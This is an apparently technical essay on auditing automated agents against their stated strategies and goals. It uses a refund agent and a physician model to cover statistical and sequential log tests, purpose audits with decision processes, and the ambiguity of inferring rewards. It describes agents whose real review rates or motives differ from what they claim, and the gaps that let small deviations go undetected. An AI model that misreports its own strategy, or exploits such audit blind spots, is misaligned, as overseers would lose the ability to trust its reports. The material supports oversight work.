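For a stated rate of 20% and α = 1%, ln(1/α) is about 4.6. The results depend heavily on how far the real rate is from the stated one:

| Real rate of review | D | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.223 | 21 |
| 10% | 0.0367 | about 125 |
| 18% | 0.00128 | about 3,600 |
| 19.9% | 0.0000031 | about 1.5 million |

When the gap between an agent's real rate and its stated rate is small, halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of cases needed to detect it. Within weeks, most organizations could catch an agent that skips half of its reviews, but one that skips a tenth might go unnoticed for a year.

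The formula gives the number of cases at which a typical log just reaches the threshold, so an unlucky auditor will need more. With 125 cases, an auditor using exact binomial probabilities can reject the stated strategy if the log shows 14 or fewer reviews. An agent with a real review rate of 10% will have a count that low about 73% of the time. Catching it 95% of the time takes roughly 210 cases.

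In a very large log, even a trivial gap between the stated and actual rates can look like a contradiction. With two million cases, an auditor could contradict "one in five" because the real rate is 19.9%, though nobody who says "one in five" in conversation means to rule out a difference that small. The auditor should decide in advance how large a gap would matter and test for a gap of that size.

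### When the probabilities change with the history

A test that checks only the share of claims reviewed would pass an agent that reviews exactly one claim in each successive block of five. If the agent had chosen 20 of 100 claims at random, the chance of such an even spread would be about one in 5.6 million.

Many strategies also have no single rate to test, because the probabilities shift with what has happened so far. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, illustrate the difficulty with an agent that chooses among three actions. The account gives different probabilities at every step:

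| Step | Stated chances of actions 1, 2 and 3 | Action taken | Its chance divided by the highest chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3, 0.1, 0.6 | 2 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | 1 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.7, 0.1, 0.2 | 3 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0, 0.4, 0.6 | 3 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 | 2 | 0.50 |

If a stated strategy gives every recorded action some chance of occurring, the auditor can't reject it outright, as Albrecht and colleagues point out. Finding that it fits the log better than rival accounts doesn't show that it is true, since all of them may be false.

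The last column scores each action by how probable it was relative to the agent's most probable action. The average score here is 0.47, but it would be about 0.81 if the agent were following its stated strategy. Counting every possible sequence of five actions shows that an agent following that strategy would average 0.47 or less only about once in 300 times. Five actions can therefore be enough to contradict a stated strategy, if the auditor chose the score before seeing them.

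Nobody can count through every sequence of 10,000 actions. The test by Albrecht and Ramamoorthy uses simulation instead, and works as follows.

1. The auditor chooses one or more score functions, which measure how well a sequence of actions fits the stated probabilities. One is the score in the table. Another compares the stated chance of each action taken with the chances of actions drawn from the account. A third compares how often the agent took each action overall with the average that the account predicts.
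2. At each recorded history, the algorithm draws an action using the stated probabilities. This builds a comparison sequence that an agent following the account might have produced. The algorithm subtracts its score from the real sequence's score, then averages the differences over all the steps so far.
3. It draws many more sequences in the same way, 50 in the main experiments, and compares each with the comparison sequence. The results show how large the difference tends to be when the account is true.
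4. It fits a curve to those simulated differences. The curve is a skew-normal distribution, a bell curve that can lean to one side, because the differences are often lopsided early on.
5. It divides the height of the curve at the real difference by the height at the peak. If the result is below 0.01, it rejects the account.

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy argue that the differences eventually follow a normal distribution. Their proof treats the successive terms in the average as independent, which seems wrong because each term reuses the actions in the previous one. The conclusion still seems to hold for the first two scores, because the total is a weighted sum of separate draws.

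They call the number in the last step a p-value, but it is a ratio of two heights rather than the usual tail probability, the chance of a difference at least as extreme as the one observed. On an ordinary bell curve, the height at z standard deviations from the peak is exp(−z²/2) times the peak height. This ratio drops below 0.01 only when z is above about 3.03, which happens by chance about 0.24% of the time. A standard 1% test would reject at 2.58.

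On a single look, then, the test wrongly rejects a true account about a quarter as often as its label suggests. It also needs roughly 40% more cases to reject a false one. (These figures assume that the fitted curve is right, and a fit to 50 simulated values will sometimes be off.)

#### What the simulations found

In their first experiments, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy used agents that followed random sequences of probabilities and did not react to each other. They ran 1,000 interactions of 10,000 steps each, giving the test the agent's true strategy in half of them and a wrong one in the other half. They repeated this for agents with 2, 10 and 20 possible actions. With suitable scores, the test's accuracy was often close to 100% and did not fall as the number of actions grew.

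Checking overall frequencies alone did very badly at rejecting wrong strategies. Random probabilities average out over thousands of steps, so every agent takes each action about equally often. Two agents can therefore behave quite differently at every step and still have the same totals. The same problem would arise if the refund agent reviewed 35% of claims in the morning and 5% in the afternoon, with equal numbers of claims in each, because its totals would match those of an agent that reviewed 20% all day. Adding either of the other two scores fixed this, although one combination needed much more evidence when there were many actions.

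The second set of experiments used agents that adapt to the other player, in 78 simple two-player games. Some followed decision trees, some were small neural networks, and some mixed fixed and random behaviour. The test still did well at accepting correct strategies, but had mixed results at rejecting wrong ones, whichever scores it used.

The decision trees show why. Each branch depends on what the other player did earlier, and a player with regular habits may never trigger some branches. If the stated strategy is wrong only on those branches, the log won't contradict it. When the researchers made the other player act at random, so that more branches came up, accuracy improved considerably, especially for the trees, but it stayed fairly low for the neural networks. Some of the networks had nearly identical probabilities, like the agent that reviews 19.9% of claims instead of 20%, and telling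 them apart would have required far more evidence.

### Why repeated looks need a sequential test

The algorithm recomputes its verdict after every action, and these accuracy figures are the share of time steps at which the verdict was right. A test could score 99% and still reject every agent's true account at some point, if it did so at only 1% of the steps in each interaction. An auditor who acts on the first rejection needs to know the chance that the test ever rejects a true account.

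The chance of rejecting a truthful agent grows each time an auditor tests the growing log. With an ordinary 5% test, testing at five evenly spaced points raises that chance to about 14%, and testing at twenty raises it to about 25%. An auditor who kept testing forever would eventually reject every truthful agent, because random variation would at some point push the result past any fixed threshold of this kind. The same happens with a 1% test, only more slowly.

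A sequential test is one that the auditor can check as often as they like without raising the error rate above the stated limit. A simple one uses the same ratio as the sample-size formula. Suppose the auditor suspects that the refund agent reviews only 10% of small claims instead of 20%. The auditor starts with the number 1 and updates it after every claim:

- If the agent reviews the claim, multiply by 0.1/0.2, which is 0.5.
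- If the agent pays the claim, multiply by 0.9/0.8, which is 1.125.

If the account is true, the average multiplier is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 1.125 = 1, so the number has no tendency to grow, like a gambler's money in a fair game. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that the chance of such a number *ever* reaching 100 is at most 1 in 100. The auditor can therefore check the number after every claim, stop at any time, and declare the account contradicted if the number reaches 100.

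A test that allows repeated looks at the log needs more evidence to reject than one with a fixed sample. After 100 claims with 10 reviews, the number is about 39, so this test does not yet reject, although the test with a fixed sample of 100 did. Eight more payments in a row would take the number past the rejection threshold of 100. If the real review rate is 10%, the number typically reaches 100 after around 125 claims, because its logarithm grows by D per claim on average.

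The test is good at catching only the kind of falsehood the auditor had in mind. With these multipliers, the number tends to grow only if the real rate of review is below about 14.5%. An agent that reviews 18% of claims, or 30%, will usually go undetected. To catch more kinds of falsehood, the auditor can keep several numbers, each for a different suspected rate, and reject when their average reaches 100. The average is also a fair game, so the 1% limit still holds. This delays rejection somewhat, since a single successful number has to grow larger to pull the average up to 100.

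Testing several statements, like looking at the log several times, raises the chance of rejecting a true one. An auditor who tests 20 true and unrelated statements at 1% each has an 18% chance of rejecting at least one. The auditor can keep the total risk at 1% by dividing that limit among the 20 statements, so that the number for each statement has to reach 2,000 instead of 100.

The method also works for strategies that depend on what has happened so far. At each step, the auditor multiplies a running product by the probability of the agent's action under a rival account, divided by its probability under the stated strategy. The auditor can even build the rival account from earlier log entries, as long as they fix its prediction for each step before seeing what the agent did. Albrecht and Ramamoorthy's test needs no rival account, but it doesn't control the risk of a false alarm when the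 auditor checks the log repeatedly.

A good guess about the rival account can save a lot of time. Suppose the auditor suspects that the agent reviews every fifth claim. The rival account gives claims 5, 10, 15 and so on a 90% chance of review, and the others 5%. If the suspicion is right, the number passes 100 at the twelfth claim, even though the agent's share of reviews will settle at exactly one in five.

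## What can be tested when the agent states only a goal?

Suppose the refund agent gives no rules and says only that it tries to lose as little money as possible. Taken literally, this goal requires it to refuse every claim, because a refusal costs nothing, and a single payment would contradict its account. A shopkeeper would not mean this, so the auditor must also count the cost of refusing an honest customer. If the operator values an honest customer at $200, and p is again the chance of fraud, refusing a $90 claim costs 200(1 − p) dollars on average. Paying is still cheapest when p is below one in six, but refusing is cheapest when p is above 92.5%, because it then costs less than the $15 review. In between, the agent should send the claim for review. An auditor who knows p can now check the log for decisions that contradict the goal.

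Most goals take more work to test, because what the agent does now affects what it can do later. Tschantz and colleagues developed a general method for testing them, with hospital privacy rules in mind.

### From a goal to the actions it allows

The auditor starts by writing down a Markov decision process, a standard model of decisions made in sequence. It has five parts:

- the states, meaning the situations the agent can be in
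- the actions it can take
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and action
- a reward r(s, a), a number for how well action a in state s serves the goal
- a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less

The next state depends only on the current state and action, so a state has to include anything in the history that still matters.

From these parts the auditor can calculate what each action is worth to an agent that plans perfectly from then on:

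Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (the average of V over the possible next states).

V(s) is the highest Q available in state s. A perfect planner always takes an action whose Q equals V.

The auditor then compares two sets of behaviours. The first contains everything a perfect planner with the stated goal might do, however chance turns out. The second contains everything the agent could have done that would have produced this log, which is only one behaviour if the log is complete but many if it has gaps. The log contradicts the stated goal if the two sets have no behaviour in common, and is consistent with it otherwise.

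Ordinary optimisation permits some pointless actions. For example, a physician who has finished treating a patient could keep posting the X-ray around the country without making the treatment worse. Tschantz and colleagues therefore add an action called "stop", worth 0, and treat any other action as redundant if its Q is zero or less.

The method judges an action by the plan behind it, even if the plan fails. In *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies*, Tschantz, Datta and Wing (2012) surveyed 187 people to check whether they understand "purpose" this way. The survey described a hospital case worker who shares a patient's record with an outside specialist, under a policy that allows sharing only for treatment. When the case worker planned to treat the patient and the specialist failed, 95% said the case worker had obeyed the policy. When the plan was to save the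 hospital money and the specialist succeeded anyway, 71% said the case worker had broken it. However, the survey told people what the case worker was planning, and an auditor working from a log doesn't have that information.

### The physician's X-ray

The main example is a physician who sends X-rays to his own private practice. In the model, the X-ray shows the problem clearly 90% of the time, and when it does, he can diagnose at once. Otherwise he can diagnose only if his practice's test succeeds, which it does 80% of the time. The model assumes that a second opinion on a clear X-ray adds nothing. If his goal is treatment, a diagnosis is worth 12 and every other action is worth 0. If his goal is profit, each referral is worth 9 and everything else is worth 0.

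Tschantz and colleagues leave γ open. If it is 0.9, the actions have these values of Q:

| State | Action | Q for treatment | Q for profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: the patient arrives | Take an X-ray | 10.5 | 8.1 |
| 2: the X-ray is clear | Diagnose | 12 | 0 |
| 2: the X-ray is clear | Send it to the practice | 10.8 | 9 |
| 4: the X-ray is unclear | Send it to the practice | 8.64 | 9 |
| 3 or 5: the test has made a diagnosis possible | Diagnose | 12 | 0 |

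For example, sending an unclear X-ray has a value of 0.9 × 0.8 × 12 = 8.64 for treatment. In state 6 the case is over, and no action has any value.

Suppose the log shows that the physician had a clear X-ray, sent it to his practice and then diagnosed the patient. For the goal of treatment, sending the X-ray first was worth 10.8, while diagnosing at once was worth 12. The log therefore contradicts the claim that he was acting only for treatment. This contradiction holds for any γ below 1, because the referral delays the diagnosis and gains nothing.

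If the X-ray was unclear, sending it was the best action for both goals, so the log fits either. If the log doesn't record whether the X-ray was clear, the auditor has to allow for the possibility that it was unclear and the agent was pursuing its stated goal.

Tschantz and colleagues claim in both their 2011 and 2012 papers that the physician would follow the same strategy for either goal in every state. This is wrong with the rewards they describe. Under the strategy they name, he diagnoses at once when the X-ray is clear, which would earn a profit-seeker nothing, while sending the X-ray would earn 9. A profit-seeker would therefore refer every patient, rather than the one in ten referred under that strategy.

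The correction helps the auditor because the two goals require different actions for patients with clear X-rays, who make up nine in ten. The auditor can't infer the physician's motive from a log of one patient with an unclear X-ray, but a log of two patients has a 99% chance of including at least one with a clear X-ray. If the physician diagnosed that patient without a referral, he wasn't acting purely for profit.

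The physician could still be somewhat greedy. Suppose he gives profit a weight of w and treatment a weight of 1 − w. With a clear X-ray, diagnosing at once is worth 12(1 − w) to him, and sending it first is worth 9w + 10.8(1 − w), so he will diagnose at once as long as w is below about 0.12. A physician with w = 0.1 therefore behaves exactly like a devoted one in every state, and his actions can't rule out a weaker version of the claim.

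Payment rules can also hide a physician's motive. In the paper's story, the patient's insurer pays only for referrals with a medical reason. If the insurer could always tell which referrals had one, needless referrals would earn nothing, so even a physician who cared only about money would have no reason to make them. That is good for patients, but it removes the cases that would have revealed his motive.

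### Two versions of the algorithm

Tschantz and colleagues wrote an algorithm called AUDIT to automate the comparison for complete logs. The 2011 version first checks for redundant actions. In its second step, it makes a copy of the model in which, for every state in the log, all actions except the logged one carry a penalty so large that no planner would take them (241 in the physician's case, if γ is 0.9). It then compares the best achievable value of each state in the original and in the copy. If the logged actions were as good as any others, forcing the agent to take them doesn't lower these values, so they are the same in both models.

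For the needless referral, the values differ because state 2 is worth 12 in the original model and 10.8 in the copy. But the algorithm as printed reports a violation only if the values differ in *every* state. State 6 is worth 0 in both models, so the second step can't detect the paper's own example of a violation. The algorithm should instead report a violation if the values differ in at least one state. The proof of correctness contains the same error.

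The 2012 version avoids the problem with a simpler method. It solves one model and goes through the log one action at a time, reporting a mismatch if an action's Q is below V or if the action is redundant. The referral fails immediately because its Q is 10.8 and V is 12.

The check also tests whether the logged sequence is possible, and counts it as impossible if the agent took different actions in the same state. This seems too strict. If a scan and a referral are equally good ways to reach a diagnosis, a physician can alternate between them and serve the goal of treatment just as well. An auditor whose model allows such ties should drop that part of the check.

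The same algorithm can test a promise not to pursue some goal. If no perfect planner for profit would have produced the log, the auditor may conclude that the physician wasn't acting for profit. The rule about redundant actions produces an odd result when the physician sends an unclear X-ray to his practice and then diagnoses the patient. The diagnosis earns no profit in the model, so a pure profit-seeker would have stopped after the referral. The algorithm therefore finds that the log doesn't fit profit and clears him, but it would not have cleared him if he had left the patient undiagnosed. The auditor could fix this by adding a small reward for finishing the job, such as the physician's salary.

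Large models are hard to solve exactly, so the 2012 program improves its estimates in rounds and stops when a round changes them by less than a chosen amount, ε. The estimates can then be wrong by up to 2εγ/(1 − γ), so the program reports a violation only if the action would still be one with the largest possible errors. With γ at 0.9 and ε at 0.1, the margin is 1.8. Even if the estimates were exactly right, the program would report nothing, because within that margin the referral could be worth as much as 12.42 and the immediate diagnosis as little as 10.2. With ε at 0.01, it would report the referral. The approximation therefore causes no false reports, but an auditor who sets ε too high will miss real violations.

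### What the auditor leaves out of the model

A perfect planner chooses the best plan only from the options in the model. Tschantz and colleagues illustrate this with a regional store of medical records that physicians may read only for treatment. If a physician's only way to prepare is to read records, reading the most useful one always serves treatment. They then added another way to prepare, studying general medical literature, which improves the care of every patient.

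Once the model includes the option of studying, a physician with a 1 in 10,000 chance of seeing a particular patient next could rarely justify reading that patient's record, because reading it would have to improve the patient's care by about 9,700 times as much as studying would. Tschantz and colleagues suggest that a hospital could turn this into a simple rule, such as "don't read a record unless you have reason to expect the patient". The rule is sensible, but the physician's conduct is the same in both models, and the verdict changes because the auditor thought of something else he could have been doing.

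Audit time also increases quickly as the model gets richer. When the physician in the model could remember his last two actions, there were 1,088 states, and one audit took up to 27 seconds on a small laptop. With three actions there were 16,250 states, and an audit took between 4 and 70 minutes. The formula for the number of states gives 287,712 for four actions.

The auditor can also leave out one of the agent's goals. In another example, a man in Philadelphia has a business meeting in New York and an invitation to lecture in Washington. Driving to either is worth 2, flying is worth 1 and not going is worth 0. He can attend both only by flying to both, which he does. Someone who cared only about the lecture would have driven, so a test of the claim "I went to Washington only for the lecture" ends in a contradiction. The conference may then refuse to pay for his flight.

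Adding the two goals together doesn't explain his choice either. Two flights are worth 1 plus a discounted 1, which is less than the 2 he gets from one drive, and no choice of weights changes the result. Tschantz and colleagues think that he is pursuing the lecture on condition that he doesn't miss the meeting. If an agent has conditions like this, its account needs to include them before the auditor opens the log. Otherwise the operator can explain away any contradiction by supplying another goal.

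### Why many goals fit the same conduct

An auditor could set aside the stated goal and try to infer the real one from the log. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning because it infers a reward from behavior, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning, which finds good behavior for a given reward.

More than one reward always fits an agent's conduct. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell pointed out in 2000 that a reward of zero for everything fits any conduct, since an agent with nothing to gain or lose can't make a mistake. The rule against redundant actions deals with this case, because an agent with nothing to gain should stop. Doubling every reward also leaves what the agent should do unchanged, but this is harmless because the agent's preferences stay the same.

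Reward shaping is less obvious. Choose any number Φ(s) for each state, and whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to its reward. Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this never changes which strategies are optimal. The agent gains a bonus when it enters a state and pays it back when it leaves, so over the whole history the additions cancel, except for a term that depends only on where it started.

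In the physician's case, let Φ be 10 when his practice's test has made a diagnosis possible and 0 otherwise. Sending a clear X-ray now earns 0.9 × 10 = 9, the same as under the profit goal, but the diagnosis that follows earns only 12 − 10 = 2. Sending is therefore worth 9 + 0.9 × 2 = 10.8 in total, while diagnosing at once is still worth 12, so the physician has no reason to make a needless referral even though it earns him an immediate reward of 9.

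More data of the same kind won't resolve the ambiguity. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) call a reward partially identifiable when several rewards fit the data equally well, even if the data are unlimited. They work out how much ambiguity remains for several kinds of data, including expert demonstrations, and how it affects what the learned reward can be used for.

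Whether the ambiguity matters to an auditor depends on the question. If the hospital only wants to know whether patients are getting the right treatment today, it can ignore the difference between a devoted physician and one who is 10% greedy. The difference matters if the physician's practice doubles its fee. A referral then earns 18 in profit, so the greedy physician values sending a clear X-ray at 0.1 × 18 + 0.9 × 10.8 = 11.52 and diagnosing immediately at 0.9 × 12 = 10.8. He starts sending every X-ray to his practice, which the hospital could not have predicted from the old log.

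### Bad planning or a different goal?

So far we have assumed that the agent plans perfectly. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption and find a much worse ambiguity. They split an agent into a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into a strategy and includes all the agent's biases and mistakes. An observer has to infer both the reward and the planner from the strategy alone.

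For any strategy and any reward, some planner connects them. The proof takes one line: let the planner produce that strategy whatever the reward is. The physician's conduct therefore fits all of these descriptions:

- He wants to treat patients and plans well.
- He wants nothing and acts out of habit.
- He wants patients to go untreated and always picks the action that is worst for his goal.

Watching the agent for longer or in other hospitals doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the agent would do in every state.

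Armstrong and Mindermann argue that simplicity doesn't favour the sensible description over the last two, even though those seem absurd. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any planner and reward that together explain the strategy also generate it in one short step, so no such pair can be much simpler than the strategy itself. The habit explanation consists of the strategy plus a few extra symbols, which makes it about as simple as an explanation can be. The sensible explanation needs extra information because it has to specify which of the agent's actions were mistakes. The description of the physician who wants the opposite and plans backwards only adds two minus signs to the sensible one, so it is almost as simple.

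Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge a gap in their argument. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. They argue that no reasonable language would do this, but "reasonable" has no agreed definition, and they call these results semi-formal. The practical conclusion doesn't depend much on these details. People usually agree about what others want and where they go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann take this to mean that people share assumptions about goals and mistakes which they didn't get from observing behaviour.

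### Testing a goal without inferring it

An auditor has an easier job than the observer in these papers, because the account already names a goal. Tschantz and colleagues make the same distinction: their algorithm checks one given purpose, while other programs look for the most likely purpose behind a series of actions. To contradict "he referred the patient only for treatment", the auditor needs to show that a physician acting for treatment would have done something else, but doesn't need to consider which other goals would explain the referral.

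A log that agrees with the stated goal is still ambiguous, because it also agrees with every rival goal that requires the same actions. The auditor can't list all these rivals, but can usually name the few that would matter, such as profit, and look for logged situations in which they would have required a different action. If there are many such situations and the agent always did what its stated goal required, the auditor can rule out those rivals. If there are none, the log gives no reason to prefer the stated goal to those rivals.

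Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies to the part of an account that states only a goal. "We try to minimise losses" doesn't specify how well the agent plans, and for any log, some planner would produce it from that goal. To make the account testable, the operator has to add a standard of competence, for example that the agent picks the cheapest action or comes within $5 of it on average.

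### How much bad planning should an auditor forgive?

Tschantz and colleagues admit that perfect planning is too high a standard for people. The standard is fair for a program that solves an explicit model and takes the best action, but there is little reason to expect a language model to meet it.

An auditor could relax the standard by accepting any action whose value is close enough to the best. The needless referral loses 12 − 10.8 = 1.2, or 10% of the value of a diagnosis, so an auditor who tolerates losses of up to 10% would accept it. That auditor would still catch a physician who neglected his patients, since failing to take an X-ray loses 10.5 and giving up on an unclear one loses 8.64. But the hospital was worried about the physician referring patients to his own practice, which this tolerance allows. The size of the loss also depends on γ, which the auditor chose. With γ at 0.99,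 the referral loses only 1%.

The most common alternative in inverse reinforcement learning is noisy rationality, in which the agent chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(βQ), so it makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones. With a high β the agent almost always chooses the best action, and with β at 0 it chooses at random. Under this model, one needless referral no longer contradicts the stated goal, so the auditor has to count needless referrals, as with the one-in-five rule.

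The table gives the chance that a physician whose goal is treatment sends a clear X-ray to his practice, if he considers only sending and diagnosing. The last column gives the number of needless referrals in a row that would be at least 100 times as likely from a physician who always sends as from this one.

| Quality of planning | Chance of a needless referral | Referrals in a row |
|---|---|---|
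| Perfect | 0% | 1 |
| β = 3 | 2.7% | 2 |
| β = 1 | 23% | 4 |
| β = 0.5 | 35% | 5 |
| β = 0 | 50% | 7 |

Even a generous standard needs only seven patients to catch a physician who refers everyone. It may never catch one who refers 40% of patients with clear X-rays to his practice. His lawyer can say that he is an honest but careless planner with β at about 0.34, and no number of clear X-rays will contradict this.

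The auditor can look at the physician's other decisions, though. A planner that careless would also fail to take an X-ray for about 2.8% of patients, so the chance of it taking one for each of 200 patients is about 0.3%. If the physician did take all 200, and his only errors were profitable, he probably isn't careless, because carelessness would also lead to errors that lose him money.

This check works only if mistakes are random. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people also err in systematic ways, and that repeated errors of this kind mislead methods based on noisy rationality. A physician might sincerely overrate the test he invented. He would then refer too many patients and get everything else right, just like a greedy one, and the auditor would need to know what he believed. (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, in *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use*, extend the method to agents that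 can't see everything relevant to their decisions.)

When an agent promises not to pursue a goal, imperfect planning causes the opposite error. A physician who chases profit clumsily doesn't match a perfect profit-seeker, so he passes the strict test. Tschantz and colleagues suggest that the auditor also look more closely at any conduct that isn't optimal for an allowed goal and somewhat advances the forbidden one. This check only identifies cases to investigate, but it would find the physician who refers 40% of his patients with clear X-rays.

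They also suggest that an organisation may do better to use purposes as a guide for writing rules, and to audit against those rules. They expect that many hospitals would forbid physicians to refer patients to their own practices, or would require a second opinion first. Some patients would wait longer for a test they needed, but an auditor could check the log against either rule without asking what the physician wanted.

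## What if the agent acted on information that the log does not show?

We have to judge the refund agent by what it believed, as we would a physician who may sincerely overrate his own test. Its $90 rule is to pay if it estimates the chance of fraud at less than one in six, and to send the claim for review otherwise.

Suppose 10% of $90 claims are fraudulent, and the agent receives a private alarm about some of them. The alarm rings for 80% of fraudulent claims and 10% of honest ones. Out of 1,000 claims, it rings for 80 of the 100 frauds and 90 of the 900 honest claims. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives

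chance of fraud after an alarm = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.17, or about 47%.

Without an alarm, the chance is 0.02 / 0.83, about 2.4%. An agent that follows its rule therefore reviews the 170 claims with an alarm and pays the other 830.

If the log omits the alarm, all 1,000 claims may look alike to the auditor. An auditor who puts the chance of fraud at 10% for each claim would conclude that the agent should have paid them all, since a $15 review costs more than the expected loss of $9. The auditor would then count 170 correct decisions as mistakes. But if the auditor allows for an alarm that only the agent observed, the agent can defend either action in any single case, and the auditor can't tell whether it chose correctly. The auditor could infer from a review that the alarm rang, but only by assuming that the agent follows its rule, which is what the audit is testing.

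### Planning on beliefs

The method of Tschantz and colleagues for testing a stated goal assumes that the agent always knows which state it is in. A partially observable Markov decision process drops this assumption. It adds to the ordinary model a set of observations and a probability O(o | s′, a) that the agent observes o when action a has led to state s′. The agent no longer knows its state, so it keeps a belief b, which gives a probability to every state. After each action and observation it updates the belief:

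b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s), divided by the sum of the same expression over all s′.

T is the probability of moving from s to s′. The sum gives the probability of each state after the action, and O then gives more weight to the states in which the observation was likely. The belief contains everything in the history that matters for the future, so the agent can plan over beliefs just as an agent that knows the current state plans over states.

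Tschantz, Datta and Wing adopted this model in *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use*. They treat information as used for a purpose if the agent used it while planning to serve that purpose. To detect this, they work out what a planner without the information would do and compare that with the log. In the refund example, such a planner estimates a 10% chance of fraud and pays every $90 claim. If the claims are otherwise alike, a review in the log contradicts the statement "we minimise losses and never use the alarm". A payment does not contradict it, because planners with and without the alarm both make payments.

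This helps only if the auditor knows that the alarm exists and roughly how accurate it is, because an auditor can't include an unknown source of information in the model.

### Actions that no belief can justify

An auditor who doesn't know what the agent saw can still ask whether any belief would justify the action. For example, suppose the agent's stated goal is to lose as little money as possible, and an honest customer is valued at $200. The agent also has a fourth option, which is to pay half the claim at once and the rest when the customer posts the item back. The operator estimates that this costs $10 in goodwill if the customer is honest, while a fraudster would keep the $45 paid at the start.

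| Action | Cost if the claim is honest | Cost if it is fraudulent |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | $0 | $90 |
| Review | $15 | $15 |
| Refuse | $200 | $0 |
| Pay half | $10 | $45 |

The first three actions keep their earlier ranges. Paying is cheapest when the chance of fraud is below one in six, refusing is cheapest when it is above 92.5%, and reviewing is cheapest in between. Paying half is never cheapest, so it contradicts the stated goal whatever the agent saw. It comes closest when the chance of fraud is exactly one in six, where it costs $15.83 on average, while paying and reviewing each cost $15.

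If the agent instead paid a random 7/18 of such claims and reviewed the other 11/18, the average cost would be $9.17 for an honest claim and $44.17 for a fraudulent one, which is 83 cents less than the half payment in both cases. Comparing the half payment with one alternative at a time would miss this, because each alternative costs more in one of the two columns.

This is an instance of a general result in decision theory. With finitely many states and actions, an action is not optimal under any belief if and only if some other action, or a mixture of other actions, has lower loss in every state. The "if" direction has a short proof. Expected loss under a belief is an average over states, so a mixture with lower loss in every state has lower expected loss under every belief. The mixture's expected loss is also an average over the actions in it, so under each belief at least one of those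 actions has lower expected loss than the original action.

The other half follows from a game between a defender, who picks a belief to make the suspect action look good, and a critic, who picks a replacement action and wins whatever it saves. If the suspect action is not best under any belief, a critic who knows the defender's belief can always save at least some fixed amount. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that the critic can guarantee the same average saving without knowing the belief, by choosing replacements at random in the right proportions. This guarantee holds even if the defender is certain of one state, so the mixture is cheaper on average than the suspect action in every state. In the refund example, the guaranteed saving is the 83 cents.

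Few real decisions are bad enough to fail this test. If the agent can only pay, review or refuse, no single decision will contradict its goal. But knowing the agent's sources narrows the range of beliefs it could have held. If the alarm is its only private information, its belief is either 2.4% or 47%. Both are below the 92.5% needed to justify a refusal, so a refusal would contradict the goal.

### What later outcomes reveal

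Months later, the shop may know which claims were fraudulent, and the auditor can then test the $90 rule without seeing the alarm. If the agent followed the rule, it put the chance of fraud below one in six for every claim it paid and at one in six or more for every claim it reviewed. If those estimates were accurate, then on average fewer than one in six of the paid claims should turn out to be fraudulent, and at least one in six of the reviewed claims should.

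| How the agent decides | Fraud among paid claims | Fraud among reviewed claims | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews when the alarm rings | 2.4% | 47% | Passes |
| Reviews 17% of claims at random | 10% | 10% | Fails on reviews |
| Pays when the alarm rings, reviews the rest | 47% | 2.4% | Fails on both |
| Pays everything | 10% | No reviews | Passes |

The second agent could defend any single review by claiming private grounds for suspicion, but that defense fails for the 170 reviews as a whole, because good grounds would have led it to find more fraud.

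The auditor can make the test stricter by dividing the log by anything the agent could see. If the agent knew how old each customer's account was, fraud among payments to new accounts should also stay below one in six. Dividing the log by facts that emerged afterwards would be a mistake. For example, paid claims that later drew a complaint from the bank will contain plenty of fraud even if the agent did everything right.

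The fraud rate in a finite log will differ from the true rate by chance. If the true rate is one in six, 100 paid claims will include 25 or more frauds about 2% of the time. To check as outcomes arrive, an auditor can use the earlier sequential test, doubling the number for each fraud among the paid claims and multiplying it by 0.8 for each honest one. The limit of 100 again keeps false alarms to 1%, as long as the claims are unrelated. A ring of fraudsters who submit thirty claims in an afternoon, before the shop has exposed any of them, could push the number up even if the agent made no mistake.

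Missing outcomes cause more trouble. If half the frauds among paid claims are never detected, a real fraud rate of 25% will look like 12.5% and pass the check.

A failed test doesn't show whether the agent broke its rule or estimated badly. But an operator who claimed that the agent follows its rule and estimates accurately has to give up one of those claims.

### No improving action switches

Caplin and Martin (2011) worked out the general form of this test in *A Testable Theory of Imperfect Perception*. They allow the decision maker almost any private perception, including faulty memory and selective attention, but assume "rational expectations", meaning that the decision maker understands how its perceptions relate to the likely results of each action. They point out that without this kind of limit, a suitably distorted view of reality could rationalise any behaviour.

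Let ω be the state of the world (here, whether a claim is honest or fraudulent), P(a, ω) the share of cases in which the state was ω and the agent took action a, and u(a, ω) the value of the result. The condition, called "no improving action switches", requires for every action a that the agent took and every alternative â that

Σ_ω P(a, ω) u(a, ω) ≥ Σ_ω P(a, ω) u(â, ω).

In other words, taking all the cases in which the agent did a and switching every one to â must not produce a better total. For the paid $90 claims, with review as the alternative, the condition is

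−90 × P(pay, fraud) ≥ −15 × (P(pay, fraud) + P(pay, honest)).

Dividing both sides by the share of paid claims gives a fraud rate of at most one in six. Swapping the two actions gives the limit for reviews. In the version published in 2015, Caplin and Martin describe being unable to gain by switching every use of one action to another as the observable signature of an agent that updates by Bayes' rule and maximises expected utility.

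The condition is also sufficient, meaning that some private information would explain any data that satisfy it. For example, a hidden adviser might tell the agent only "pay" or "review" before each decision. If the fraud rate after each word makes that action the best one, a rational agent would follow the advice and produce the same log. Passing therefore shows that some information could justify the decisions, but not that the agent had it.

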